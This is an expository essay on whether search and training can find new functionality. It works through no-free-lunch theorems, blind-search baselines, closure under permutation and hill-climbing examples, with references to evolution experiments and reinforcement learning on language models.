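# How Much New Functionality Search and Training Can Find: No-Free-Lunch Theorems and Structured Problems

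## Stating the claim: the search, its budget and what counts as new

A search method looks for a good candidate by trying some of the possibilities and scoring the results. Natural selection does something like this with organisms, engineers do it with circuits and programs, and training an artificial neural network is a search over the numbers that determine the network's behaviour. People have long argued about how much such a process can find in limited time, and they often appeal to the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that no search or learning method beats blind guessing on average over all possible problems. The best-known version for search is in Wolpert and Macready's *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997). Some people cite it as a reason to doubt that evolution or AI training can produce much that is new. Several terms in that claim need to be defined before it can be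 checked.

### A hidden string of 20 bits

Suppose someone writes down a string of 20 zeros and ones and hides it, and a search method has to find it. There are 2^20 = 1,048,576 such strings. This finite set of candidates is the search space. The rule that gives each candidate a score is the objective function, for which Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, lists "fitness function" and "cost function" as other names. In the plainest version of the example the hidden string scores 1 and every other string scores 0. One scoring of one candidate is an evaluation, and the budget is the number of evaluations that the search may use. (A budget can also be an amount of computing time, which is a different thing.)

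Wolpert and Macready count only distinct evaluations, so trying the same string again does not add to the count. They do this because many real methods revisit old candidates, at a rate that depends on both the method and the problem, and the repeats would distort any comparison. A search method is then a rule that takes the candidates tried so far, with their scores, and returns an untried one. This description covers evolutionary algorithms and simulated annealing but not branch and bound, which discards whole groups of candidates by examining the scores of partial solutions.

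Search is black-box when the scores of tried candidates are the method's only source of information about the particular objective it faces. Doerr (2018), in *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics*, contrasts this with the white-box setting, where the algorithm has full access to the data that describe the problem. Blind search goes further and ignores even the scores: it tries candidates in random order, without repeats, until one passes. Culberson, in *On the Futility of Blind Search*, borrows a picture of it from a film. A blind man on a park bench twists a Rubik's cube, holds it up to a friend and asks whether this is it; the friend says no, and he twists it again. (Culberson's own usage differs a little. He applies "blind search" to the whole black-box setting and calls the baseline "random enumeration".)

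Hinton and Nowlan (1987) used an example of the same size in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*. They imagined an organism that has 20 potential connections in its neural net and gains a reproductive advantage only if all 20 are right. They compared the good net to a needle in a haystack.

### Why "can search find it?" has no answer yet

With a pass/fail score, each failure rules out one string and gives no information about the rest. Doerr defines the black-box complexity of a set of problems as the expected number of evaluations that the best black-box method needs on its worst problem in the set. For a single hidden target among |S| candidates, this is (|S| + 1)/2, exactly what blind search needs. For a string of n bits, that is 2^(n−1) + 0.5 evaluations, or 524,288.5 for 20 bits. *Choosing the Right Algorithm With Hints From Complexity Theory* (2021) concludes that no hill climber, evolutionary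 algorithm or ant colony optimiser can solve the problem in less than exponential expected time.

Now suppose the score is the number of positions in which a candidate matches the hidden string. A search can start from any string and flip one bit at a time, keeping each flip that raises the score and undoing each one that lowers it. It finds the target in at most 21 evaluations. If a match is instead worth 1 point in the first position, 2 in the second, 4 in the third and so on, the search can work out from a single total exactly which positions match, and it needs at most two evaluations. Only the feedback has changed, because the target and the million strings in the space are still the same.

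The information a method starts with matters just as much. If it has the first ten bits, 1,024 candidates remain and blind search needs 512.5 evaluations on average. If it has the whole string, it needs one. A quick success is therefore weak evidence for the power of search until we know how much of the answer the method started with. Culberson makes the same point with graph colouring, the task of giving linked nodes different colours while using as few colours as possible. An algorithm might be given the whole graph, only the fact that it faces some graph-colouring problem, only the fact that the problem belongs to a broad class with checkable solutions, or nothing except the goal of minimising some function of bit strings. Anyone who claims that a search "can solve" the task has to say which of these they mean.

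With pass/fail feedback and a budget of 1,000 evaluations, blind search has about one chance in 1,049 of finding the string. With 524,288 evaluations it has an even chance, and with 1,048,576 it is certain to find it. Whether it is reasonable to say that search can find this string therefore depends on the budget, and the claim is incomplete without it.

The same problem arises outside toy examples. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment is contingent on maintaining adaptive potential* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) describes the long-term experiment that Richard Lenski began with twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli*. The medium contained plenty of citrate, which the cells could not use as food. After 15 years, cells in one population evolved the ability to use it; after 30 years, the other eleven populations still had not. *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when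 modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* describes another experiment, in which citrate was the only carbon source. Several independent mutants that could use it arose within 12 to 100 generations, through the same class of genetic change. When citrate is the only food, even a crude ability to use it decides whether a cell grows. This feedback need not explain the whole gap, since Leon and colleagues also consider the genetic and ecological events that prepared the one successful population. But a reader who knew only one of the two experiments would badly misjudge how hard this function is for evolution to find.

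### Choosing the unit of cost

Hinton and Nowlan's simulation shows how easily the unit used to measure a search can change the result. Genes fixed some of the 20 connections and left others open, and each organism tried random settings of the open ones during its life. An organism whose fixed connections were all correct could find the rest by chance, so being nearly right was rewarded. The search succeeded after far fewer than 2^20 organisms, while a purely genetic search never solved the problem. Each organism ran many learning trials, though, so the search is much larger when measured in trials than in organisms. Hinton and Nowlan justify counting organisms on the grounds that a trial is much faster and takes much less energy than producing a new organism. That is a fair argument about biology, but it doesn't automatically apply to a computer, where the trials might take up most of the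 computing time.

A search can also use few evaluations and still take a long time to run. Wolpert and Macready's results do not cover wall-clock time. Doerr gives the example of finding the largest group of nodes in a graph that are all linked to one another. A black-box method can use one evaluation per pair of nodes to find out whether they are linked, work out the largest group on its own, and submit it as the final evaluation. For 100 nodes, this takes only 4,951 evaluations. However, the work between the last two evaluations may take exponential time, because no one knows a fast algorithm for the problem. A proof that a search needs few evaluations therefore does not show that it runs quickly, although a proof that it needs many does set a minimum running time, since every evaluation takes some time.

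### Search and learning

Search, or optimisation, aims to find a candidate with a high score, while learning aims to predict cases that the learner has not seen. In Wolpert's account, a search method keeps adding new points to its data in order to find the best one. A supervised learning method estimates the whole function from a fixed set of examples and is judged by its error outside those examples.

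In the hidden-string example, a learner might receive 1,000 scored strings and have to predict the scores of the other 1,047,576. Under pass/fail scoring, it can answer "0" every time and make at most one mistake, but this doesn't help it find the string. Under the matching-positions score, 1,000 random examples would almost certainly be enough to identify the hidden string, and a learner that identified it could also predict every other score. Whether success at prediction and success at search go together therefore depends on the objective function.

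There are separate no-free-lunch theorems for search and for supervised learning, and training a neural network involves both. The training procedure searches for parameter settings with a low error on the training examples, and people then judge the network by what it does with new inputs. Anyone who argues from a no-free-lunch theorem should make clear which one they are using.

### What counts as new

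New functionality is a behaviour or design that passes a stated test and that the method did not already produce at its start. This definition lets us test whether a search has found anything new. Without such a definition, someone can nearly always deny that a result is new by saying it was implicit in the starting materials, which is true in the sense that the hidden string was in the search space all along.

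The test for what counts as new has to be set before the result is known. *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems* (Wong, Cleland and colleagues, 2023) proposes a general law about the growth of function in evolving systems, and it likewise ties function to a stated degree of performance that a configuration must reach. The test is growth on citrate in the presence of oxygen for the bacteria, and an exact match for the hidden string.

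*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of definition to a language model. It tests whether reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely, can give a model a procedure that it could not carry out before. The puzzles come from an old browser game about sorting robots, rewritten in a programming syntax that the researchers invented so that it could not have appeared in any model's training data. A program counts as a solution only if it passes every test case. The starting model solved none of the puzzles in one family, even with 128 attempts at each. After training in stages, it reached a full pass rate of 100%.

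A score of zero in 128 attempts shows that a behaviour is rare at the start, but it cannot show that the behaviour is absent. The hit rate is the probability that one proposed candidate passes the test, and the number of attempts needed is about one divided by the hit rate. A model with a hit rate of 2.3% on some puzzle would still fail 128 independent attempts in a row about one time in twenty. Even blind search has a hit rate of one in 1,048,576 on its first try at the hidden string. "Did not already produce" therefore always means "did not produce in a given number of attempts", and a claim of novelty should state that number.

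The hit rate also affects whether a method can improve at all. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) explains that a model that never samples a correct answer gets zero reward on every attempt, so its gradients are zero and training doesn't change its parameters. Sun and colleagues had this problem when they rewarded only complete solutions. They overcame it by first rewarding the fraction of test cases that a program passed, which serves much the same purpose as the matching-positions score for the hidden string.

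Results of this kind depend heavily on the starting point. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports gains at 128 attempts only where the original training had not covered the task heavily and the new training problems lay at the edge of what the model could do. The authors think this explains much of the disagreement between earlier studies, some of which used familiar mathematics and coding tasks and others unfamiliar synthetic ones.

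The definition doesn't distinguish between a method that recombines skills it already has and one that acquires an operation it lacked. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) includes an experiment on the second, harder case, in which a model trained on basic skills had to build a kind of search tree. Building the tree requires splitting a set of points along a given dimension, a step the training had left out. The basic skills did not transfer strongly. Both kinds of result can count as new functionality if the starting method fails the test. A critic who thinks that only a new operation should count has to write that into the test, for instance by choosing tasks that no combination of the existing skills will solve.

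### Two claims to judge

The impossibility claim is that search cannot produce real novelty and can only rearrange or sharpen what is already there. Stephen Meyer's argument for intelligent design is one version. *How Strong Is the Case for the RNA World?* reports his view that biological macromolecules contain information that chance cannot create. The article's author agrees that working sequences are a small fraction of all sequences, but would rather ask whether prebiotic chemistry can generate functional molecules with specified sequences. That seems the better question for similar arguments about machines too, because it replaces the contested word "information" with something whose success rate can be measured. Sun and colleagues describe a related position about language models, that reinforcement learning can never take a model beyond the limits of the one it started from.

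The enough-search claim is that sufficient search will find anything, and it depends almost entirely on how much search counts as enough. Culberson noticed a milder form of the claim among his colleagues, a persistent hope for a "magic bullet" algorithm that would do well on any problem. The claim is literally true for the hidden string, where 1,048,576 evaluations are enough. But for a 100-bit string with pass/fail feedback, a machine that scored a billion candidates a second would need about 20 trillion years on average.

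To judge either claim, we need to specify the search space, the pass test, the budget and its unit, the feedback, and what the method knows at the start. We also need to work out what blind search would find with the same budget and check whether the conditions of the no-free-lunch theorem hold. If they don't, we need to account for the knowledge built into the method and our assumptions about the problems that actually occur. We also need to look for time limits that remain even when a problem has structure. The evidence to examine is then how common working candidates are, whether partial successes lead towards them, and what evolution, training and program search have found so far.

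## Working out what blind search would find in the same budget

Suppose a method finds a working program after a trillion evaluations. What blind search would have found with the same budget depends on the number of candidates in the search space (N), the number of those that pass the test (T), and the number of distinct evaluations in the budget (m).

### The chance of success and the average wait

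Blind search without repeats is equally likely to try any group of m candidates. Let C(N,m) stand for the number of different groups of m that one can choose from N. The search fails only when its whole group comes from the N − T candidates that do not pass, and there are C(N−T,m) such groups. This gives

chance of at least one success = 1 − C(N−T,m) / C(N,m).

This is awkward to compute when the numbers are large, but a simple approximation works when the budget covers only a small part of the space. Each evaluation then fails with probability about 1 − T/N, and the probability of m failures in a row is about exp(−mT/N), where exp(x) means 2.718... raised to the power x. The chance of success is therefore roughly 1 − exp(−mT/N). When this chance is small, it is close to mT/N, so doubling the budget doubles it. The approximation gets worse as the search covers more of the space. With one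 target and half of all candidates tried, the true chance is 50% but the approximation gives 39%.

The average wait has a simpler formula, (N + 1)/(T + 1) evaluations. In a random ordering of all N candidates, the T passing candidates split the other N − T into T + 1 runs: one before the first passing candidate, one after the last, and one in each gap between. Some runs may be empty, but by symmetry they all have the same average length, (N − T)/(T + 1). Blind search works through the first run and succeeds on the next evaluation, so on average it needs (N − T)/(T + 1) + 1 = (N + 1)/(T + 1) evaluations. Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* gives the same figure for every non-repeating black-box method, averaged over all functions with T solutions.

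| Search space | Passing candidates | Budget | Chance of success | Average evaluations to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20-bit strings | 1 | 1,000 | 0.095% | 524,288.5 |
| 20-bit strings | 10 | 1,000 | 0.95% | about 95,000 |
| 60-bit programs | 1 | 1 trillion | 0.000087% | about 5.8 × 10^17 |
| 60-bit programs | 800,000 | 1 trillion | 50% | about 1.4 trillion |

There are 2^60, or about 1.15 × 10^18, programs of 60 bits. If exactly one of them passes, blind search has a little less than a one-in-a-million chance of finding it in a trillion evaluations. A trillion is close to 2^40, so this is about as likely as guessing the hidden 20-bit string on the first try. A method that finds the program within that budget was either extremely lucky or used something that blind search lacks.

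That conclusion depends on T, though. If 800,000 programs would pass, blind search has an even chance of finding one with the same budget, and a success would be unremarkable. Those programs would still make up less than one in a trillion of the whole space. For most real tasks, N and m are easy to state, but people have to estimate T.

The number of trials blind search needs also depends on how strict the test is. In *Evaluation of Evolutionary and Genetic Optimizers*, English (1996) calculated how many random trials it takes to reach the best few candidates of any finite function, ranked by score. 458 trials give a 99% chance of finding one in the top 1%, and 921,029 trials give a 99.99% chance of finding one in the top 0.001%. These figures do not depend on the size of the space, so they hold for 60-bit programs as well as 20-bit strings. Blind search may therefore need only an afternoon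 to find a design better than 99% of all designs, and that design can still be some way from the best. Under the matching-positions score for the hidden string, a candidate in the top 1% may still have five of its 20 bits wrong.

Trying candidates in a random order without repeats normally requires a record of everything tried so far. Culberson suggests a version that needs less memory, which starts at a random string, counts upwards, and wraps around at the end. With a single target, it needs the same number of evaluations on average as random order. It can take longer when several targets are adjacent.

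### Comparing a search with the baseline as it runs

Wolpert and Macready recommend comparing a method with random search on the same problem, throughout the run. Each time the method finds a new best score, one can compare the number of evaluations this took with the number random search would have needed to beat the previous best.

Suppose a hill climber searches for the hidden string using the matching-positions score, and tries the 20 possible one-bit changes to its current string in random order. The formula (N + 1)/(T + 1) gives the average number of tries needed to find an improvement, both for the hill climber and for blind search. For blind search, N is the number of strings in the whole space and T is the number with a higher score than the current string. For the hill climber, N is 20 and T is the number of bits that are still wrong.

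| Positions correct so far | Blind search: average evaluations to improve | Hill climber: average evaluations to improve |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| 15 | 169 | 3.5 |
| 18 | 47,663 | 7 |
| 19 | 524,288.5 | 10.5 |

Blind search and the hill climber perform almost equally well at the start, because about two-fifths of all strings are better than one with 10 correct positions. The hill climber gains its advantage later, when better strings are rare in the whole space but still common among the neighbours of the current string. A short trial covering only the first few improvements would miss nearly all of that advantage. Rapid early progress is not evidence that a method suits a problem, since blind search also makes rapid progress early on.

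### Wolpert and Macready's theorem and why it is true

The comparison above covers one scoring rule, while Wolpert and Macready's Theorem 1 is about the sum of the results over every possible scoring rule.

Let X be the search space and Y the set of possible scores, both finite, and write |X| and |Y| for their sizes. Each of the |X| candidates can have any of the |Y| scores, so there are |Y|^|X| possible objective functions f. Let d be a sequence of m scores, and let P(d | f, m, a) be the probability that method a obtains exactly that sequence in its first m distinct evaluations of f. The theorem states that for any two methods a and b,

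Σ_f P(d | f, m, a) = Σ_f P(d | f, m, b),

where Σ_f means the sum over all the functions. The equation holds for every m up to |X| and for every sequence d.

The original proof uses induction on m, but counting also works. For a method that makes no random choices and any sequence of scores y1, y2, ..., ym, we count the functions that make the method produce that sequence.

The method always starts with the same candidate, x1, so the function must give x1 the score y1. The method's rule then uses y1 to choose the next candidate, x2, which must be different from x1, and the function must give x2 the score y2. Continuing in this way fixes the scores of m different candidates. The other |X| − m candidates can have any scores, because the method has not tried them yet. So exactly |Y|^(|X|−m) functions produce the sequence.

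This number doesn't depend on the search method. Another method would try different candidates, and different functions would produce the sequence, but just as many would. If a method makes random choices, we can repeat the count for each possible outcome of those choices and average the results, which gives the same number.

If all functions are equally likely, each of the |Y|^m possible sequences of m scores has the same probability whichever method is used. The theorem therefore covers every performance measure that depends only on the scores, such as the best score found so far or the number of evaluations before the first pass. On each of these measures, every method has the same average as blind search.

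This proof requires that the method never repeat a candidate. If x2 were the same as x1, the first score would determine the second, and the count would be wrong.

### All eight functions on three candidates

We can check the theorem by hand in a small case. Suppose there are three candidates, A, B and C, and each scores 0 or 1, so there are 2^3 = 8 possible functions from candidates to scores. The "alphabetical" method tries A, then B, then C. The "middle-first" method tries B first, then A if B scored 1 or C if B scored 0, and then the remaining candidate.

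| Scores of A, B, C | Alphabetical: scores in order of trial | Middle-first: scores in order of trial | Evaluations to first 1: alphabetical | Evaluations to first 1: middle-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | never | never |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 3 |
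| 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both methods produce each of the eight possible score sequences exactly once. After two evaluations, each pair of scores (0,0; 0,1; 1,0; 1,1) has come up for two functions, as the formula |Y|^(|X|−m) = 2^(3−2) predicts. Over the seven functions that contain a 1, both methods need 11 evaluations in total to find a 1. Their averages are the same even though middle-first uses earlier scores to choose the next point and alphabetical does not.

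The table also shows that two methods can have the same average but different numbers of wins. Middle-first is faster on three functions and alphabetical is faster on two. The totals match because alphabetical wins by two evaluations on one of its functions, while middle-first never wins by more than one. Wolpert and Macready wrote in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Search* that if one algorithm beats another on some functions, then "loosely speaking" the reverse happens on exactly as many others. They needed that qualifier because the numbers of wins can differ, as they do here. Wolpert later stated the result more carefully, weighting each win by its size.

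Wolpert and Macready call this kind of asymmetry a head-to-head minimax distinction. It exists when one method beats another by some amount on at least one function, but the other never beats it by that amount. Here the amount is two evaluations. Someone who mainly wanted to avoid falling far behind the other method would have a reason to choose alphabetical, even if they knew nothing about the function they faced. So the theorem removes only those reasons for preferring one method to another that rest on the average over all functions.

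It is unclear how much these distinctions matter in practice. Wolpert and Macready proved that the distinctions can exist, using an example about the same size as this one, and that they disappear if the two methods try no candidates in common, as could happen with two hill climbers that start far apart. They did not know how often such distinctions occur or how large they can be. More than twenty years later, Wolpert still listed the subject as future research. He speculated that it might eventually justify cross-validation, the common practice of choosing between learning methods by testing them on data held back from training.

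### Why climbing and descending tie

Wolpert and Macready point out that, under the theorem, a hill climber is no better than a hill descender at finding the highest score when performance is averaged over all functions, even though the descender moves to the neighbour with the lowest score. Both methods tie with blind search on this average.

Descending can beat climbing if each string scores one point for every position in which it differs from the hidden target, and the target itself scores 21. A hill climber then moves away from the target and stops at the opposite string, which scores 20. A hill descender moves towards the target until only one bit differs, and finds it when it tries flipping that bit.

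The theorem gives every function the same weight, regardless of how likely it is to occur, so this one counts as much as any other even though it looks contrived and most people wouldn't expect to encounter it. Most of the functions in the average are arbitrary tables of scores in which a string's score gives no information about its neighbours' scores, so moving uphill neither helps nor hurts.

Wolpert and Macready conclude that when a method does well on a few test problems, this is evidence about problems of that kind, and people comparing algorithms should be wary of extending it to others.

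A search method that only ties with blind search can still be fast, because blind search is itself fast on some functions. English warns against assuming otherwise. On an arbitrary table of scores, high scores are as common as low ones and are scattered throughout the space, so any method soon finds a good one. The hidden string with pass/fail scoring is hard because it has only one good candidate. Each of the 1,048,576 possible hidden strings defines a different scoring function, and all methods tie on this set of functions too. They tie because the set is closed under permutation, meaning that reshuffling which string gets which score always produces another function in the set.

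### Culberson's adversary

Culberson proves the tie with almost no algebra. He imagines an adversary inside the black box who has no function in mind when the search begins. When the search submits a new string, the adversary picks a score at random and writes it down. If the search submits the same string again, the adversary repeats the recorded score.

No method can do better than any other against this adversary, because each new string a method submits is equally likely to receive any of the possible scores. Once the search has tried every string, the adversary's notes form a complete function, and every function was equally likely to result. Playing against the adversary is therefore the same as searching a function drawn at random beforehand. English similarly compares the candidates to identical roulette wheels, where the method chooses only the order in which to spin them.

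Despite its name, the adversary picks scores at random, which gives the average of 524,288.5 evaluations. An adversary trying to make the search fail could answer "fail" to every guess at the hidden string until only one string remained, forcing the search to use all 1,048,576 evaluations.

Culberson then changes the game so that the adversary never gives the same score twice. Each function now has exactly one best string, and the argument still holds. So a method with a budget of m evaluations finds the best of the 2^n strings of n bits on only a fraction m/2^n of these functions. For 20 bits and 1,000 evaluations, this is about one function in 1,049. For 100 bits and a million evaluations, it is less than one in 10^24, and no improvement to the method can raise it. If a method reliably finds the best string within such a budget on the problems people give it, those problems must be a very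 unusual selection from the set of all functions.

The proof also shows that the theorem assumes an adversary with enough memory for an arbitrary table of scores. For pass/fail scores on 60-bit strings, the full table takes up 2^60 bits, or about 144 million gigabytes. Culberson asks whether all methods would still take exponential time on average if the adversary had only a modest amount of memory, and says he does not have an answer. He expects that this limit would still allow most of the interesting functions.

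### One given problem, and the limits of the theorem

The theorem doesn't rank methods on a single problem. In the table of eight functions, when only A has the 1, alphabetical search finds it on the first evaluation and middle-first search takes three. Someone who faces one particular problem can therefore have an excellent reason to choose one method over another, and the average over all functions is irrelevant to that choice.

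A related result, however, applies to single problems. Wolpert and Macready show that, for any fixed function, the share of all possible deterministic methods that reach a given score within m evaluations equals blind search's chance of reaching it. For the hidden string and a budget of 1,000, about one method in 1,049 succeeds. If blind search would beat a method more than half the time, then more than half of all possible methods would also beat it, which Wolpert and Macready call "hardly a stirring endorsement" of that method.

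The theorem applies only to finite search spaces and finite sets of scores, which covers anything that runs on a digital computer. It can also fail when the objective changes during the search. Wolpert and Macready prove a similar tie for changing objectives, but it averages over all the ways the objective could change. If the kind of change is known, methods can differ. Suppose the candidates are arranged in a row and every score moves one place to the right after each evaluation. Unlike other methods, one that also moves one place to the right each time will keep getting the same score.

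Because the theorem counts only distinct evaluations, a method that repeats itself can do worse than blind search. *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (2019) describes the remedy, which is to store past scores so that the method never evaluates the same candidate twice. Repeats can matter a lot in small spaces. Random guessing with no memory needs 1,048,576 guesses on average to find a hidden 20-bit string, about twice as many as blind search without repeats. In a space of 60-bit programs, a trillion random guesses would include only about 430,000 repeats, so the loss is negligible. A method that stays in one small region could still repeat itself often, even in a large space.

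The theorem also doesn't account for wall-clock time, which can reverse a comparison between methods. Suppose a sophisticated method takes 1,000 times as long as blind search to produce and score each candidate. Blind search has about one chance in a million of finding the single 60-bit program when both methods make the same number of evaluations, but nearly one in a thousand when both get the same computing time, because it can then make 1,000 times as many attempts.

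The theorem also does not cover methods such as branch and bound, which use the scores of partial solutions. Suppose a test could check the first ten bits of the hidden string separately from the last ten. Blind search would need 512.5 evaluations on average for each half, or 1,025 altogether, instead of 524,288.5.

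## Checking whether the theorem's conditions hold

Nobody faces every possible function, so we need to know which smaller sets of problems the theorem still covers. *The No Free Lunch and Problem Description Length* (Schumacher, Vose and Whitley, 2001) proves a sharper version of the theorem. For a set of equally likely functions, all non-repeating black-box methods perform equally on average if and only if the set is closed under permutation.

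### Why closure makes methods tie

If every arrangement of a fixed collection of scores over the candidates is equally likely, the scores are like shuffled cards dealt face down, one to each candidate. A searcher who has checked a few candidates knows which scores are left, but each of those scores is equally likely to belong to any of the remaining candidates. It therefore makes no difference which candidate the searcher checks next.

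Every closed set consists of one or more complete groups of this kind. With three candidates (A, B and C) and scores of 0 or 1, there are four groups: the function with no 1s, the three functions with one 1, the three with two 1s, and the function with three 1s.

If one arrangement of scores among the candidates never occurs, methods can differ in how quickly they find the best candidate on average. Suppose exactly one of three candidates, A, B and C, scores 1, and it is equally likely to be A or B but is never C. A method that tries A, B and then C finds it in 1.5 evaluations on average, while one that tries C, B and then A needs 2.5.

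The general proof uses the same idea. Suppose the set contains a function f but not g, a reshuffle of f. One method tries the candidates in a fixed order, and another tries them in the correspondingly reshuffled order. A method gets a point only if its complete run produces exactly the scores the first method would get on f. The first method gets the point on f, but the second could get it only on g, which is not in the set.

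This shows only that some pair of methods differs on some measure of performance. As Marshall and Hinton (2009) point out in *Beyond No Free Lunch*, the difference could be tiny, and most pairs of methods might still perform identically.

### When some functions are likelier than others

The sharpened theorem still assumes that every function in the set is equally likely. Igel and Toussaint (2004) removed this assumption in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions*. They proved that all methods tie if and only if any two functions with the same collection of scores are equally likely. Functions with different collections of scores can differ in probability.

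Knowing how many solutions exist doesn't help a searcher choose between methods. Suppose there is a 90% chance that exactly one 20-bit string passes and a 10% chance that a thousand do, and in each case every set of strings of that size is equally likely to be the set that passes. These odds affect how long the search is likely to take, but only information about which strings are more likely to pass would give a reason to try one before another.

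English had earlier proved that all methods tie under a stricter condition, in which the candidates' scores are independent and all follow the same distribution. The hidden string with pass/fail scoring doesn't meet this condition, because if one string passes, all the others fail. All methods still tie on it, because every string is equally likely to be the one that passes.

A small departure from equal probabilities can matter a lot when the baseline is low. Suppose the string of 20 zeros has a 1% chance of being the hidden one, and the other strings share the remaining 99% equally. With a budget of 1,000 evaluations, a method that tries the zeros first succeeds about 1.09% of the time, which is about eleven times the 0.095% rate of blind search.

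No method's chance of success can exceed blind search's by more than the amount of probability we would have to move between functions with the same collection of scores to make those functions equally likely. Here, that amount is about one percentage point.

### Why counting closed sets does not settle the matter

Igel and Toussaint, in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, counted the closed sets. The number of different collections of scores is C(|X|+|Y|−1, |X|), where |X| is the number of candidates and |Y| the number of possible scores. A closed set includes or excludes each group as a whole, so the number of non-empty closed sets is

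2^C(|X|+|Y|−1, |X|) − 1.

With three candidates and two scores there are four groups, and therefore 2^4 − 1 = 15 closed sets. There are eight functions altogether, which form 2^8 − 1 = 255 non-empty sets, so about 6% of the sets are closed. With eight candidates there are nine groups and 511 closed sets, out of about 1.2 × 10^77. The fraction is then about 4.4 × 10^−75. (Igel and Toussaint's paper puts it far below 10^−170, which doesn't agree with their own formula.)

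A set of functions picked at random is therefore almost certain not to be closed. But real problems don't arise that way, and Igel and Toussaint ask whether the few closed sets might be the important ones. At least one closed set describes a familiar problem, guessing a randomly chosen password with no feedback except "wrong", which is the hidden-string problem with pass/fail scoring.

The count also makes no distinction between tiny and large departures from closure. Suppose we learn that one 20-bit string is not the hidden one. The set of remaining problems is no longer closed, and a method that skips this string needs an average of 524,288 evaluations, compared with 524,288.5 for blind search.

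The same objection applies to another result of Igel and Toussaint, that a randomly chosen probability distribution has zero chance of meeting their condition. The condition requires probabilities to be exactly equal, but any advantage is already negligible when they are nearly equal. To show that a search can do much better than blind search, we have to describe the problem's structure and work out how much searching it saves.

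### Two kinds of feedback for the hidden string

Under pass/fail scoring, the 1,048,576 possible functions form a closed set, so no non-repeating method can improve on blind search's average.

Under the matching-positions score there are also 1,048,576 functions, one for each possible hidden string. Each function assigns the same collection of scores: one string scores 20, twenty score 19, 190 score 18, and so on. The number of ways to assign these scores to the strings has about a million digits, but the set contains only 1,048,576 of those assignments. In every function in the set, flipping one bit of a string changes its score by exactly one point, and almost any reshuffling of the scores would destroy this property.

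This property lets a hill climber finish within 21 evaluations. It needs one for the starting string and at most one for each bit, since each flip fixes a bit permanently. The average is 20, because the last bits are sometimes already right. Blind search needs about 26,000 times as many.

Randomly reshuffling the scores over the strings changes neither the collection of scores nor blind search's average. But before the reshuffle, every string that scored 19 had the target among its 20 neighbours, whereas afterwards such a string has only about a one in 52,000 chance of this. Wallace (2021), in *Minimal Conditions for Beneficial Local Search*, describes the same construction, a set containing a function and all its reshuffles, and notes that no local search can beat blind search on that set.

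The advantage disappears only if the searcher doesn't know the reshuffle. If someone applied one fixed reshuffle to all the functions and revealed it, the searcher could undo it and still finish within 21 evaluations. The hill climber is fast because it changes strings in a way that fits how the scores are arranged. Its designer has to know enough about the problem to choose that way, or choose it by luck.

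### A checklist for real problems

A person who cites the theorem should be able to show that the problem meets all of these conditions.

| Condition | Example in which it fails |
|---|---|
| Functions with the same collection of scores are equally likely | Neighbouring candidates usually have similar scores |
| The search never evaluates the same candidate twice | Two encodings produce the same design |
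| There are finitely many candidates and scores | Candidates are points on a continuous line |
| The score is the only information returned | The search also receives a gradient |
| Performance depends only on the scores seen | A game player has to face opponents it has not met |

Two results of Igel and Toussaint make the first condition easier to check. The first uses the largest difference between any two scores within a single function in the set. If neighbouring candidates never differ by that much, the set is not closed, because some reshuffle of the function with that difference would put its best and worst candidates next to each other. With the matching-positions score, neighbours differ by 1 and the full range is 20, so the set is not closed. With pass/fail scoring, the target differs from its neighbours by the full range, so this test does not rule out closure.

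The second result concerns local minima, which are candidates that score lower than all their neighbours. A function on 20-bit strings can have up to 524,288 of them. The parity function, which depends only on whether a string has an odd or even number of ones, reaches this maximum because flipping any bit changes its value. If reshuffling a function in a set could produce the maximum number of local minima, but no function in the set has that many, the set is not closed.

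Neither result gives the size of the advantage. Suppose the hidden string scores 2, its 20 neighbours score 1 and everything else scores 0. The set passes the steepness test, but each score of 0 rules out at most 21 strings, so even the best method needs at least about 25,000 evaluations on average. That is roughly 21 times fewer than blind search needs, but far short of the 26,000-fold advantage under the matching-positions score.

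Wallace gives conditions under which moving to a random neighbour is more likely to bring an improvement than a blind guess. Neighbours must tend to have similar scores, and they must not be disproportionately likely to be worse than the current candidate. Good candidates must also become rarer as scores approach the best possible. Many practical problems seem to meet these conditions, because their scores are sums of many small terms and a small change affects only a few of them. For example, one common problem is to set 100 true/false variables to satisfy as many short logical clauses as possible. If each clause has three variables, changing one variable affects only about 3% of the clauses. But the conditions concern the next improvement, so even when they hold, a search can get stuck before it reaches the best candidate.

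A set that is not closed can still be hard to search. *Optimization of Sums of Bivariate Functions* (Müller, 2025) studies scores that are sums of terms with two variables each. We can check with three bits that this set is not closed. In any such sum, the strings with an odd number of ones have the same total score as the strings with an even number. The product of the first two bits is one such function, and it gives 1 to 110 and 111 and 0 to the rest. If we move the two scores of 1 to 000 and 011, the totals no longer match, so the new function is outside the set. Müller shows that some methods do better than others on these sums, but that finding the best candidate is NP-equivalent, so no one knows a fast algorithm for the general case.

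Marshall and Hinton treat a second visit to a candidate as a visit to an extra copy of it. The copy must have the same score as the original, but most reshuffles would give the two different scores, so the enlarged set of functions is not closed under reshuffling.

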